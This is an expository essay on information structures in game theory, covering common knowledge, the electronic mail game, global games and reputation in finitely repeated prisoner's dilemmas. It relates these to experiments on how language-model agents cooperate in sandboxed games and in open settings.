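# What agents know about the game: information and rule transparency in sandboxes and open multi-agent settings

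## What agents are told in a sandbox and what they lack outside it

A language-model agent is a program that chooses its actions by querying a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. It may place an order, answer a supplier or negotiate a price for a person or organisation, which economists call its principal. When it meets an agent with a different principal, the result for each side depends on what both agents do. Much of the evidence on whether agents cooperate in such encounters comes from small games borrowed from economics. Researchers run these games in a sandbox, a closed test environment whose designer fixes the rules, payoffs and participants and describes them to the players.

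In an open setting, the participants, incentives or rules may be unknown, private or changing, so an agent has to act without much of the information a sandbox designer would have included in its instructions. This information can change which move is best even when the stakes stay the same.

### Three games

A game in the mathematical sense consists of a set of players N, the strategies Sᵢ available to each player i, and a function uᵢ that gives player i's payoff for each combination of strategies. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) writes this as Γ = (N, (Sᵢ), (uᵢ)) and adds information, meaning what each player knows when choosing, as a further element. An agent's co-players are the other participants whose choices affect its payoff. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their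 own strategy.

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard game about cooperation. These are the payoffs that Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, uses, with the row player's points first:

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who defects gets 5 rather than 3 if the co-player cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the co-player defects. But if both defect, each gets 1, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each player does better by not cooperating, but all do worse if nobody cooperates than if everyone does.

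In the stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone.

| | Co-player hunts stag | Co-player hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Hunting the stag together is an equilibrium here, because nobody gains by deserting a partner who is sure to go for the stag. Hunting hares is another. The difficulty is that each hunter is unsure what the other will do. If a hunter puts probability p on the partner's choosing the stag, the stag is worth 4p on average and the hare 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2, so the stag is the better choice only when p is above 2/3. In a riskier variant of Affonso's, with 5 for a shared stag, 0 for a failed one, 4 for a hare against a stag hunter and 3 for a hare each, the threshold rises to 3/4.

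The public goods game extends the dilemma to groups. In the version that Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, gave to language models, each player receives 10 points a round and puts some number C of them into a pool. The experimenters multiply the pool by 1.6 and divide it equally. With two players and total contributions of T, a player's gain for the round is

(10 − C) + 1.6T/2.

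A player who contributes a point therefore gives up 1 and gets back 0.8, while the co-player gains 0.8 without giving up anything. Each player ends the round with 16 if both contribute everything, and with 10 if neither contributes. If only one contributes everything, that player ends with 8 and the other with 18. Long and Teplica also ran the game with four players and the same multiplier, which reduces a contributor's return to 0.4 per point, so an agent must know how many others are playing to know its own incentive.

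### Knowing the game, and knowing that others know it

*A Strategic Topology on Information Structures* (2024), a work of economic theory, separates the base game (the possible actions and the payoffs) from the information structure (the players' beliefs about the state of the world and about each other's beliefs). The same base game can have many information structures, so an experimenter can change who knows what without changing the payoff table.

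A fact is mutual knowledge in a group if every member knows it. It is common knowledge if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, everyone knows that, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who each arrive in class knowing that the instructor will be late. Each may think that she alone knows. When one of them says it aloud, nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but each now knows that the others know too.

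Language-model experiments do not always meet the stricter standard. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) turned each payoff table into text, sent the game separately to two models, and called this a game with full information. Both models then have the rules, but neither can know from its own private message alone that the other has received the same one. A model may well infer this, but that is still a weaker condition than hearing it announced.

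Hao and colleagues define a game of complete information as one in which the available strategies and all the payoffs are common knowledge. Information is incomplete if at least one player does not know some feature of the game, such as a co-player's type. "Type" here means everything private about a player that matters to the game, including its payoffs, its beliefs, and any fixed strategy it follows. Hao and colleagues write that complete information lets players "perfectly anticipate" what others will do, which is too strong, because two players in a stag hunt can know every payoff and still not know whether the other will hunt stag or hare.

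Players have perfect information when they can observe each other's moves in turn and recall the entire history of play. A haggler who has seen every offer in a negotiation but doesn't know what the goods cost the seller has perfect but incomplete information. The prisoner's dilemma above has complete but imperfect information, because both players know the payoff table but neither sees the other's current choice. When a game repeats and players see past actions only with error, in aggregate or not at all, game theorists call this imperfect monitoring.

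### One prompt and one purchase

Affonso prints a condensed prompt from the seventh round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Like the prompts of Akata and colleagues, it has three blocks, which contain the rules, the history and a question. The actions have the neutral labels J (cooperate) and F (defect), so that the wording does not push the model either way. The model is told that it is playing with another player and must choose J or F each round. It is also given the points, the total of ten rounds, and the record so far: both players chose J in the first four rounds, then the model chose J and the other player chose F in the next two. The prompt ends with the question of which action the model chooses.

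In an ordinary purchase outside the sandbox, a woman might ask her agent to buy a used laptop for at most 600 dollars, and the shop might have its own agent to handle offers. This example is invented, but Affonso points to shopping assistants that already execute purchases.

| What an agent may know | The ten-round prompt | The laptop purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Two options, one choice per round | Partly known: does an accepted offer bind the shop? Can it add fees afterwards? |
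| Own payoffs | All four: 3, 0, 5 and 1 | Partly known: a price ceiling, but not how much battery life is worth to the buyer |
| Others' payoffs | Given where both choose alike; otherwise the model must assume symmetry | Unknown, including the shop's reservation value (the worst terms on which it would still sell) |
| Horizon (how many rounds the game will last) | Ten, of which this is the seventh | Unknown: the shop may break off after the next offer, and the buyer may or may not return |
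| Number of players | Two | Unknown: other buyers may want the same laptop |
| Identity of players | "Another player" | Little beyond the shop's name: the counterpart may be a person, a script or a language model |
| Full history | Every move by both sides | This conversation only, not what the shop offered anyone else |

The middle column is not quite complete either. "Another player" could be a different language model or a fixed script such as tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move. Affonso used both. The condensed text also omits the other side's payoffs when the choices differ, though a model already familiar with the prisoner's dilemma can almost certainly infer them. The same information doesn't fully determine how models play, since Affonso's 25 models cooperated at rates from 1.5 to 71.5 per cent.

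Other experimenters fill in the list differently. Long and Teplica do specify the co-player, as "one other AI agent" in some games and by model name in others. In the two-player games the name is false, so GPT-4o was told that it was playing GPT-4o when its co-player was Claude Sonnet 4. The history they give each model shows only total contributions. In a two-player game, a model can subtract its own contribution to find the other's, but in a four-player game it cannot tell who held back. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) specifies "many rounds" where Affonso's prompt gives a number, and it lists the payoffs under the heading "Points to YOU". These differences make it worth checking a sandbox item by item before calling it fully specified.

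### What changes when one item goes missing

The question can now take an exact form. Keep the agent as it is, with the same model and the same goal, and keep the base game as it is. Remove one of the seven items from what the agent knows. How does its behaviour change? If c(I) is the share of cooperative choices under information structure I, and I₋ₖ is the same structure without item k, the quantity to measure is

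Δₖ = c(I₋ₖ) − c(I).

In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models played a prisoner's dilemma that always lasted 15 rounds. They could see the current round number but had no information about when the game would end. Average cooperation stayed between 0.89 and 0.95 through round 15. The first version of the paper compared this with the theoretical prediction for players who know when the game ends, and the second version withdrew the comparison because the models did not know. Estimating the effect of hiding the game's length would require matching games in which the models were told the length. The models could also exchange messages, which may have helped them cooperate.

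Deleting an item also changes the wording of the prompt, and models can respond to new wording for reasons unrelated to knowledge. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) describes a test for this using a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with constant payoffs and 30 simulations per condition, in which only the persona, the framing of the instructions and the format of the memory vary. To support a claim about missing knowledge, the deletion must have a larger effect than such changes do. The agent will also replace the missing fact with a guess, so the measured change partly reflects that guess.

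One might expect Δₖ to be negative, with less knowledge meaning less trust and less cooperation. It can go either way.

Knowing when a game ends can change which strategy is rational. When both players in a prisoner's dilemma know that round ten is the last, defection in that round carries no later penalty, so both defect. Then nothing in round nine can affect round ten, so they defect in round nine too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This reasoning, called backward induction, requires the players to know which round is last. Akata and colleagues note that with an unknown number of rounds, players can in theory profit from partly cooperative strategies. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts defection as the rational choice in one-shot and finitely repeated prisoner's dilemmas. In the infinitely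 repeated game, it scores how close the players come to the best attainable payoffs, so mutual defection scores poorly.

Knowledge about the co-player can do similar damage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells David Hume's story of two farmers whose corn ripens at different times and who could each save the other's harvest. The farmer who would have to help first refuses because she knows the other's payoffs and knows that he is rational, so she can infer that he would not return the favour. Without that knowledge she may still refuse, but it no longer follows that she must. In the stag hunt, by contrast, uncertainty about a partner who would in fact cooperate can only hurt, and it does so when it pushes p below the threshold.

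Experiments with language models give mixed evidence on whether more information increases cooperation. In *NetworkGames* (2025), agents with assigned personalities played with their neighbours in a network. When the researchers removed information about the local social norm, cooperation fell from about 45 to about 25 per cent. Removing the history between a pair of players had little effect. *CoopEval* (2026) compared two reputation systems and found slightly more cooperation under the one that gave less information about a co-player's past, although the paper acknowledges that the wording of the longer record may explain the difference.

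An older result offers the clearest comparison because the model and game stay the same and only the information about the co-player changes. In 2023, Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 play a co-player that defected once and cooperated ever after. GPT-4 never cooperated again after that defection. When the researchers told it in advance exactly what the co-player would do, it defected in every round, which earned it the most points. When they told it only that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, it resumed cooperating in round three.

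## Common knowledge of the rules, and what happens when it falls slightly short

In the experiment by Akata and colleagues, each of the two language models had the payoff table but could not be sure that the other had it. A second message could tell each model that the other has the table, but neither would then know that the other had read the second message. In some games, the remaining uncertainty matters however many such messages the models receive.

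### The electronic mail game

Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, gave the standard example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* works through it with two players, Lizzi and Joanna, who each choose A or B. The world is in state 1 with probability 0.51 and in state 2 with probability 0.49. If both choose A in state 1, or both choose B in state 2, each player gets 2. A player who chooses B while the other chooses A loses 4 in either state. All other payoffs are 0.

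Only Lizzi learns the state. In state 1, her computer sends nothing. In state 2, it sends a message to Joanna's computer, which automatically sends back a confirmation. Lizzi's computer then confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message is lost with a small probability e, so the exchange eventually stops. Each player sees how many messages her own computer has sent and then chooses an action.

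If state 2 were common knowledge, both choosing B would be an equilibrium worth 2 each. With the messages, neither ever chooses B:

1. In state 1 Lizzi chooses A, which is her best choice there.
2. Suppose Joanna receives nothing. Either the state is 1 (probability 0.51) or it is 2 and the first message went missing (probability 0.49e). With e = 0.01, state 1 is about a hundred times as likely. A is then worth about 1.98 to her on average and B at best −3.94, so she chooses A.
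3. Suppose the state is 2, and Lizzi has sent one message and had no reply. Either her message went missing, with probability e, or it arrived and Joanna's reply went missing, with probability (1 − e)e. The probability that the loss was her own message is therefore

   z = e / (e + (1 − e)e) = 1/(2 − e),

   which is more than one half. In that case Joanna has heard nothing and chooses A. Even if Joanna would choose B in the other case, B is worth at most −4z + 2(1 − z) = 2 − 6z to Lizzi, which is below −1. A is worth 0, so she chooses A.
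4. Suppose Joanna has received one message, sent one reply and heard nothing more. By the same calculation, her reply probably went missing. Lizzi is then in the position of step 3 and chooses A, so Joanna does too.

The same reasoning applies after every further message. With e = 0.01, the computers send a hundred messages on average in state 2 before one is lost. By then both players know the state, know that the other knows it, and so on for almost a hundred levels. They still choose A and get nothing. *Faulty Communication*, a later paper on variations of the game, found that the result also holds when the messages are timed more realistically, and when there are more than two players, as long as they never all meet at once.

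Players can coordinate without infinitely many levels of knowledge. *Coordination in an email game without “almost common knowledge”* (2003) adds a mediator who informs both players in the same way, and coordination on B becomes possible again if messages fail rarely enough. Suppose the mediator sends each player one message in state 2, and each message is lost independently with probability e. A player who receives hers knows the state but not whether the other player knows it, which is less than Lizzi knows after a single reply. But she assigns probability 1 − e to the other player having received a message too. If players who receive a message choose B, her expected payoff from B is 2(1 − e) − 4e, which is above 0 whenever e is below one third.

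So the depth of the players' knowledge matters less than how confident they are at each level. B is worth choosing only if the other player will choose it with probability above 2/3, the same threshold as in the first stag hunt of the previous section. The mediator's messages make each player more confident than that. In Rubinstein's game, by contrast, each player thinks the other is more likely than not to be one message behind. Game theorists describe this difference using common p-belief, which means that everyone assigns a fact a probability of at least p, everyone assigns a probability of at least p to everyone doing so, and so on.

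### A stag hunt with slightly blurred payoffs

This result can also arise without lost messages in a global game, where each player sees the payoffs with a small private error. *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (Van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) uses a version in which the stag is worth 1 to each hunter if both hunt it and 0 to a hunter who tries alone, while a hare is worth x whatever the other does. If x is common knowledge and lies between 0 and 1, hunting the stag together and hunting hares are both equilibria.

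Now let each hunter estimate x by looking around the forest, with independent errors, and let x sometimes fall outside the range from 0 to 1. A hunter whose estimate is above 1 goes for the hare whatever the other does. A hunter whose estimate is just under 1 thinks the other's estimate is about as likely to be higher as lower, so there is roughly an even chance that the other's estimate is above 1 and the other goes for the hare. Hunting the stag is then worth about 1/2 at most and the hare nearly 1, so this hunter takes the hare too. The same reasoning then applies to a hunter with a slightly lower estimate, and so on down to 1/2, where the hare is worth no more than an even chance of a stag. A matching argument starts from estimates below 0, where the stag is always better, and works up to 1/2. Each hunter therefore hunts the stag if the estimate is below 1/2 and the hare if it is above,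 however small the errors are.

If the hunt needs all n hunters, the threshold falls to 1/n, so a group of ten will hunt the stag only if a hare is worth less than a tenth of a hunter's share of the stag. Under common knowledge, hunting the stag would be an equilibrium for any x below 1.

The stag hunt paper builds on the same two economists' *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993), which covers games with two players and two actions each. As the errors shrink towards zero, the players must choose the risk-dominant equilibrium. In a symmetric game, this is the one whose action is better when the co-player is equally likely to choose either action. In the first stag hunt of the previous section, the stag is worth 2 against such a co-player and the hare 2.5, so slight private noise leads both players to choose the hare, and each gets 2 points less than if both had chosen the stag. This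 usually happens in stag hunts that people find hard, but not always. If the hare in the global game is worth only 0.4, the noise rules out the bad equilibrium and leaves the stag.

The errors must also concern something the players have in common. Van Damme and Carlsson give a counterexample in which each hunter independently has a small probability e of meeting a tempting hare. If the hunt needs all n hunters, hunting the stag remains an equilibrium for those who meet no such hare as long as (1 − e)ⁿ⁻¹ is at least x. With e = 0.01 and x = 0.9, ten hunters can still cooperate, but fifty cannot.

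### A last round that everybody knows

In a prisoner's dilemma of known length, common knowledge has the opposite effect. The backward induction described in the previous section extends defection from the last round to the first. To defect in the next-to-last round, a player has to know that the other will defect in the last round regardless. One round earlier, a player has to know that the other knows this. Each earlier round adds a level, so defection in the first of ten rounds depends on nine levels of knowledge about the other player. The players don't need to know the exact length, since a commonly known maximum is enough to start the argument.

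The conclusion holds for every Nash equilibrium, not only for stricter kinds of equilibrium. Milchtaich and Weiss (2002), in *Acquired Cooperation in Finite-Horizon Games*, point out that in a Nash equilibrium there can be no last round in which anyone cooperates with positive probability, so there can be no cooperation at all.

Neyman (1999), in *Cooperation in repeated games*, proved that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds, T, is enough to allow cooperation. "Small" has three parts:

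- The players always know T to within some fixed number of rounds, K. In an earlier version of the paper, *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, that number is one.
- With probability 1 − ε they know T exactly, and this knowledge is mutual to order εT. If ε is 0.01 and T is 1,000, everyone knows that everyone knows, ten levels deep. Backward induction to the first round would need 999.
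- The deviation of T from its expected value is exponentially small.

Under these conditions, an equilibrium of the repeated game can come as close as one likes to any average payoffs that are feasible (the players could produce them by some pattern of play) and individually rational (nobody gets less than they could secure alone). In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, that includes 3 points a round for each player. Milchtaich and Weiss note that the construction needs some probability, possibly tiny, that play goes on for an arbitrarily long time. Constant defection also remains an equilibrium, so cooperation is possible but not guaranteed.

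Neyman's information structure is rather artificial. Salmi (2024), in *Private Information about the Game Horizon*, reaches a similar result in a more familiar situation, where two business partners each know privately when they will leave, and the partnership ends when the first one does. Working lowers a player's own payoff by P and raises the partner's by R, with R greater than P. If a partner who will leave after tomorrow shirks today, the other will shirk tomorrow. If she works today, he will work tomorrow unless that is his last day too. If he works, she can shirk and still gain R. Working today is therefore worthwhile if R times the probability that he is staying longer is at least P. With P = 1 and R = 3, a probability of one third is enough.

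This simple strategy stops being an equilibrium if the two leaving dates are too likely to coincide by design, which with those payoffs means a probability of 1/2 or more. But Salmi constructs another equilibrium, in which the partners begin to randomise between working and shirking as their own dates approach. At almost any correlation short of certainty, average payoffs get close to those of full cooperation when the partnership is expected to last long enough. If the dates are certain to coincide, cooperation disappears. In 1982, Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson had already obtained cooperation in games of known length by making players unsure of the co-player's type instead of when the game ends.

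A small loss of common knowledge tends to hurt coordination when it concerns the payoffs, but can help cooperation when it concerns when the game ends. Each argument starts from a situation in which one action is best whatever the co-player does, and works outward through what the players believe about each other. In the electronic mail game and the blurred stag hunt, that situation is state 1 or a forest so full of hares that the stag isn't worth the trouble. It affects play because the players lack common knowledge that it hasn't occurred. In the prisoner's dilemma, the situation is the last round, and the players need common knowledge of when it comes to carry defection back to the first round.

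### People with and without common knowledge

Experiments with people mostly point the same way as these results, but the effects are smaller. In *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014) asked participants to choose between working alone for a certain profit and working with a partner for a possibly higher one, which they would get only if the partner made the same choice. Some pairs learned the payoffs separately, some from a messenger who told both, and some from a loudspeaker that both could hear. More people chose to work with a partner in the loudspeaker condition than in either of the others. The four experiments had 1,033 participants in total, according to *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative* in the magazine Pacific Standard.

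Peters and colleagues repeated the study in 2019 with 247 participants. The share who chose to work together was 39 per cent with only first-level knowledge, 43 per cent with second-level knowledge, 55 per cent with third-level knowledge and 70 per cent with common knowledge. They excluded another 345 participants, more than they kept, which is a reason for some caution about the exact percentages.

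*The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004), a closer test of global games, found a much smaller effect. It used a game modelled on a speculative attack against a currency, in which attacking pays only if enough players join in. Some sessions gave everyone the same public information about the payoffs, and others gave each player a private signal. Participants in both attacked once the payoffs passed some threshold. With private signals the thresholds were closer to the global-game solution, and with common information they moved towards the equilibrium that pays the players most. These differences were in the predicted direction but small. In theory, there are several equilibria with common information and only one with private signals, yet coordination was about equally predictable in both.

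Uncertainty about a game's length does not by itself remove common knowledge of a maximum, so experiments on uncertain endings need more careful reading. In *Finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments without a commonly known end*, Bruttel, Güth and Kamecke (2012) removed that common knowledge by giving one player the true number of rounds, R, and the other R − 5, without saying who had which. A player with the signal 20 knows that the game lasts 20 or 25 rounds. If it lasts 25, the partner's signal is 25, and the partner must consider 30 possible. The same reasoning applies to each higher signal, so both players know that the game is finite, but no maximum is common knowledge. Mutual cooperation until the second-last round and constant defection are then both equilibria. In the experiment, many players cooperated past their own signal.

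Bruttel, Felgendreher and colleagues (2019), in *Strategic ignorance in repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments*, let 384 participants decide whether to learn the length of a game that could run from 7 to 17 rounds. About 22 per cent preferred not to know. Cooperation at the end depended on what the pair knew:

| Who knew the length | Cooperation in the next-to-last round | Cooperation in the last round |
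|---|---|---|
| Both players | 38% | 14% |
| One player | 29% | 18% |
| Neither player | 33% | 30% |

Pairs who did not know the game's length avoided the final drop in cooperation and cooperated more in the first round. In the middle of the game they cooperated less than informed pairs, though not significantly, perhaps because any round might be the last and players did not want to cooperate while their partner defected. Total earnings did not differ significantly. There were very few uninformed pairs, and most had at least partly chosen not to know the length, so they may have included more trusting people. These limitations make the experiment weak evidence that hiding the length increases cooperation, though it is good evidence about how cooperation changes over time.

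### Whether anyone reasons that far

A reasonable objection to this theory is that real players do not think through ninety-nine levels, or even nine, and the 2019 experiment supports it. Everyone knew that no game would last beyond round 17, so backward induction predicts defection in every round, whatever else the players knew. Yet informed pairs still cooperated 38 per cent of the time one round before the end. In the other experiments Salmi reviews, cooperation also falls sharply near the end, and the fall starts earlier when people have played a similar game before. Experienced players seem to reason back a few more rounds, but still not close to the first.

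People can also arrive at the global-game solution without the long chain of reasoning. In symmetric games, it is the same as the best reply to a simple guess that every possible number of cooperating co-players is equally likely. *An experimental test of the global-game selection in coordination games* (Heinemann, 2024) tested asymmetric games, where the two predictions differ, and found that the simple guess predicted individual choices better. The theory may therefore have been right about symmetric games for a reason that has little to do with levels of knowledge.

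The objection weakens the extreme predictions more than the role of public information. A player who follows Rubinstein's argument for only three steps has no reason to choose A after ten confirmations and may well risk B. But participants in the replication did respond to what their partners knew, most of all to common knowledge, which a loudspeaker provides without anyone having to count levels. Limited reasoning also reduces the benefit of hiding when a repeated prisoner's dilemma will end. Players who would defect only in the last round or two lose little by knowing when those rounds come, and an unknown end can make them nervous much earlier.

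## Not knowing a co-player's type in games of known length

Neyman's theorem shows that slight uncertainty about how long a game will last can lead players to cooperate. Uncertainty about the other player can have the same effect, even when both players know which round is the last. To show this, game theorists first need a way to describe a game that its players don't fully know.

### From an unknown game to an unknown type

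A player who doesn't know the co-player's payoffs doesn't know which game she is in, so she can't look up its equilibrium. The economist John Harsanyi found a way round this in the late 1960s. He imagined that chance moves first and draws a type for each player from a probability distribution. Each player learns only her own type, works out how likely the various types of the others are, and chooses what is best for her on average. In symbols, player i of type tᵢ chooses the action xᵢ that maximises

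Σ π(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) · uᵢ(xᵢ, s₋ᵢ(t₋ᵢ), t),

where π is the distribution, t₋ᵢ stands for the types of the other players, s₋ᵢ(t₋ᵢ) is what those types do, and the sum runs over all the types they might have. If every type of every player does this at once, their strategies form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium.

In the laptop purchase from the first section, the buyer's agent doesn't know the shop's reservation value. Suppose half the shops would sell for 450 dollars and the other half only for 550, the laptop is worth 600 to the buyer, and the agent can make only one offer. Offering 450 gains 150 dollars half the time, or 75 on average. Offering 550 always succeeds and gains 50, so the agent should offer 450. If only a quarter of shops would sell for 450, the low offer would gain 37.50 on average, and the agent should offer 550.

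With Harsanyi's device, players no longer have to know each other's payoffs, but in the standard version the distribution over their types must still be common knowledge. In the laptop example, somebody has to supply the figure of one half, and a shop that wants to bargain well has to know that the buyer's agent is using it.

### A small chance of meeting a reciprocator

In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) used types to explain why people cooperate in games of known length. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets a > 1 and the cooperator gets b < 0. Because a + b < 2, the players can't do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating.

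The players are Rosa and Carl. Carl is an ordinary player who wants as many points as possible. Rosa is almost certainly an ordinary player too, but Carl thinks there is a probability p that she can only play tit-for-tat. Let a = 1.1 and b = −0.2.

Suppose first that the game has two rounds. Carl will defect in round two whatever happens, because no later round can punish him. An ordinary Rosa knows this, so she gains nothing by cooperating in round one and defects in both. A committed Rosa cooperates in round one and then copies Carl. If Carl cooperates in round one, he gets 1 from a committed Rosa or b from an ordinary one, and in round two he exploits the committed Rosa for a. If he defects in round one, he gets a from the committed Rosa immediately and nothing afterwards. He collects pa on average either way, so he should cooperate in round one if

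p + (1 − p)b ≥ 0.

With b = −0.2, this requires p to be at least 1/6. At p = 0.2 the left side is 0.04, so the condition narrowly holds and Carl cooperates.

So far the ordinary Rosa still defects throughout. With a third round, she has a reason to behave like the committed one:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rosa, if committed** | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| **Rosa, if ordinary** | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
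| **Carl** | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |

An ordinary Rosa gets 1 in the first round, 1.1 in the second and 0 in the third, for a total of 2.1. If she defected in the first round, her total would be only 1.1, because Carl would then know that she was ordinary and defect for the rest of the game. She therefore gains one point by waiting a round before she exploits him.

Carl has four plans to compare, since he always defects in round three:

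| Carl's plan | Average payoff | At p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate, defect | 1 + p + (1 − p)b + pa | 1.26 |
| Cooperate, defect, defect | 1 + pa | 1.22 |
| Defect, cooperate, defect | a + b + pa | 1.12 |
| Defect, defect, defect | a | 1.10 |

The first plan is the best, so the pattern is an equilibrium. Two selfish players who know the game has three rounds cooperate in the first because one of them might not be selfish. With these payoffs, longer games only add cooperation at the beginning. In a ten-round game, an ordinary Rosa can cooperate for eight rounds and Carl for nine.

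These payoffs make cooperation easier to sustain, because exploiting a cooperator earns only 0.1 more than cooperating with one. The payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 from the first section correspond to a = 2 and b = −0.5 on this scale. With those payoffs, a "small" chance of meeting a reciprocator is not always enough in a short game. Carl needs a p of at least 1/3 in the two-round game. The three-round pattern requires a p of at least 2/3, because otherwise he does better by exploiting Rosa in round one and cooperating in round two.

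In a long enough game, any chance above zero will do. The proof by Kreps and colleagues compares what an ordinary Rosa could gain by defecting with what she would lose:

1. Once it is common knowledge that Rosa is ordinary, backward induction applies and both players get 0 from then on.
2. Suppose that n rounds remain and Carl still thinks Rosa is committed with probability p. He could cooperate until she defects and then defect for good. This is worth at least pn + b to him. If he has just defected himself, he must first win back a committed Rosa, which lowers the figure to p(n − 1) + 2b.
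3. An ordinary Rosa could play tit-for-tat herself. Her total would then stay within a − b of Carl's, so she can count on at least p(n − 1) + 3b − a.
4. If she defects instead of copying Carl's cooperation, she gets at most a now and nothing later. If she cooperates, she gets at least b now and the amount in step 3 with one round fewer. Cooperating is better as long as n is above (2a − 4b)/p + 2.

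So she imitates tit-for-tat until the end is fairly near. The number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that depends on the payoffs and p, but not on the length of the game. In any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on, nobody defects while more than (2a − 4b)/p + 3 rounds remain. With a = 1.1, b = −0.2 and p = 0.01, this threshold is 303 rounds, so a game of 1,000 rounds would begin with almost 700 rounds of cooperation. At p = 0.2 the threshold is 18 rounds, although in the equilibrium above both players cooperate until only two remain. Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that their limits are loose.

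Carl learns nothing during the long cooperative stretch, because both types of Rosa do the same thing. Her moves become informative only when an ordinary Rosa might defect. Suppose that Carl's p is 0.1, and that he expects an ordinary Rosa to cooperate in the current round with probability 5/9. If she cooperates, Bayes' rule raises his p to

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 5/9) = 1/6.

If she defects, p falls to zero and stays there.

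Rosa and Carl can cooperate even if she doesn't deceive him. In another version of the model, he almost certainly knows that she is ordinary, but she can't be sure that he knows. She therefore imitates tit-for-tat in the hope that he believes it, and he plays along because he benefits too. Kreps and colleagues add further levels, in which Rosa knows that he knows but he is unsure whether she does, and the players still cooperate at each level. Backward induction requires common knowledge that Rosa is ordinary, but here the players have only a few levels of that knowledge.

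### Which types a player expects

These results depend on what the odd type does. If Carl suspects that Rosa might always defect, an ordinary Rosa gains nothing by imitating that type. Kreps and colleagues also consider a player who enjoys mutual cooperation, so that for her a is below 1. If only one player suspects that the other might be this type, both defect throughout. If both suspect it of each other, they can cooperate until the last few rounds, but constant defection is also an equilibrium, because a player who enjoys mutual cooperation still won't cooperate alone.

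Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, showed that in a long game of known length, a theorist can choose the odd type to support almost any outcome, even if that type's probability is tiny. The outcome only has to give each player more than the others could hold them down to. For example, Carl might think that Rosa could be someone who exploits him in every third round, expects him to cooperate throughout, and defects for good if he ever refuses. With a = 1.1 and b = −0.2, he would average 0.6 a round, which is less than the 1 from full cooperation but much better than 0. There is an equilibrium in which an ordinary Rosa exploits him in nearly the same way.

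The theory can explain regular exploitation just as well as cooperation, which is a serious problem if it is supposed to predict cooperation from the payoffs and a little doubt about the co-player's type.

Fudenberg and Maskin themselves suggest one reply, which is to judge an equilibrium by how believable its odd type is. Tit-for-tat does well on this test because it is simple and, as Kreps and colleagues point out, it won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournament of prisoner's dilemma strategies. Few people would expect to meet the Rosa who claims every third round. The 1982 limit on defecting rounds also holds in every equilibrium of the kind the paper studies, in which players update their beliefs and act on them at each point, so a theorist who has settled on tit-for-tat gets a prediction that could turn out wrong.

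The other reply is to base the types on evidence about people. *Explaining cooperation in the finitely repeated simultaneous and sequential prisoner's dilemma game* (2016) cites experiments in which participants valued mutual cooperation more than successful cheating, and builds a model on them. In the model, each player gets a private bonus θ, on top of the points, when both cooperate. The bonus may be large, small or negative, and its distribution is common knowledge, as in Harsanyi's device. A player who cooperates gives up 1 point and adds, say, 0.7 to both players' scores. Mutual cooperation then gives each player 0.4 + θ, while exploiting a cooperator gives 0.7, so anyone with a θ above 0.3 prefers to cooperate with a cooperator.

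Such a player may still defect if she doubts her partner. In a single round with simultaneous moves, she cooperates only if she thinks the partner will do so with probability at least 0.3/θ, which is 60 per cent when θ is 0.5. Two people who are both willing to cooperate can therefore defect because neither knows the other's type. If one moves first, the second sees that move before choosing, so only the first mover has to guess what the partner will do. The model therefore predicts more cooperation when players move in turn. Several experiments have found this, though Bolle and Ockenfels (1990) did not.

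### Tests with people

Andreoni and Miller (1993) compared ten-round prisoner's dilemmas with one-shot games. People cooperated significantly more in the ten-round games, and more in the early rounds than in the late ones. Both results fit the reputation theory, but they are averages over many players. Cooper and colleagues (1996) ran a similar experiment and looked at individuals. Only 25 per cent of the players behaved as reputation builders would, and the group cooperated for longer than the theory predicted.

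Camerer and Weigelt (1988) dealt with the problem of choosing a type by creating one. In their repeated investment game, they randomly gave a few second movers payoffs that made cooperation the better choice. As the theory predicts, first movers trusted less and other second movers defected more as the end approached. The exact frequencies fitted the theory only if first movers expected another 17 per cent of second movers to cooperate without any incentive. Camerer and Weigelt then used this figure to predict behaviour in new sessions without special payoffs, and the predictions were good. This is probably the best evidence for the theory. But when Neral and Ochs (1992) changed the payoffs in a similar game, players responded in the opposite way to what the theory predicts.

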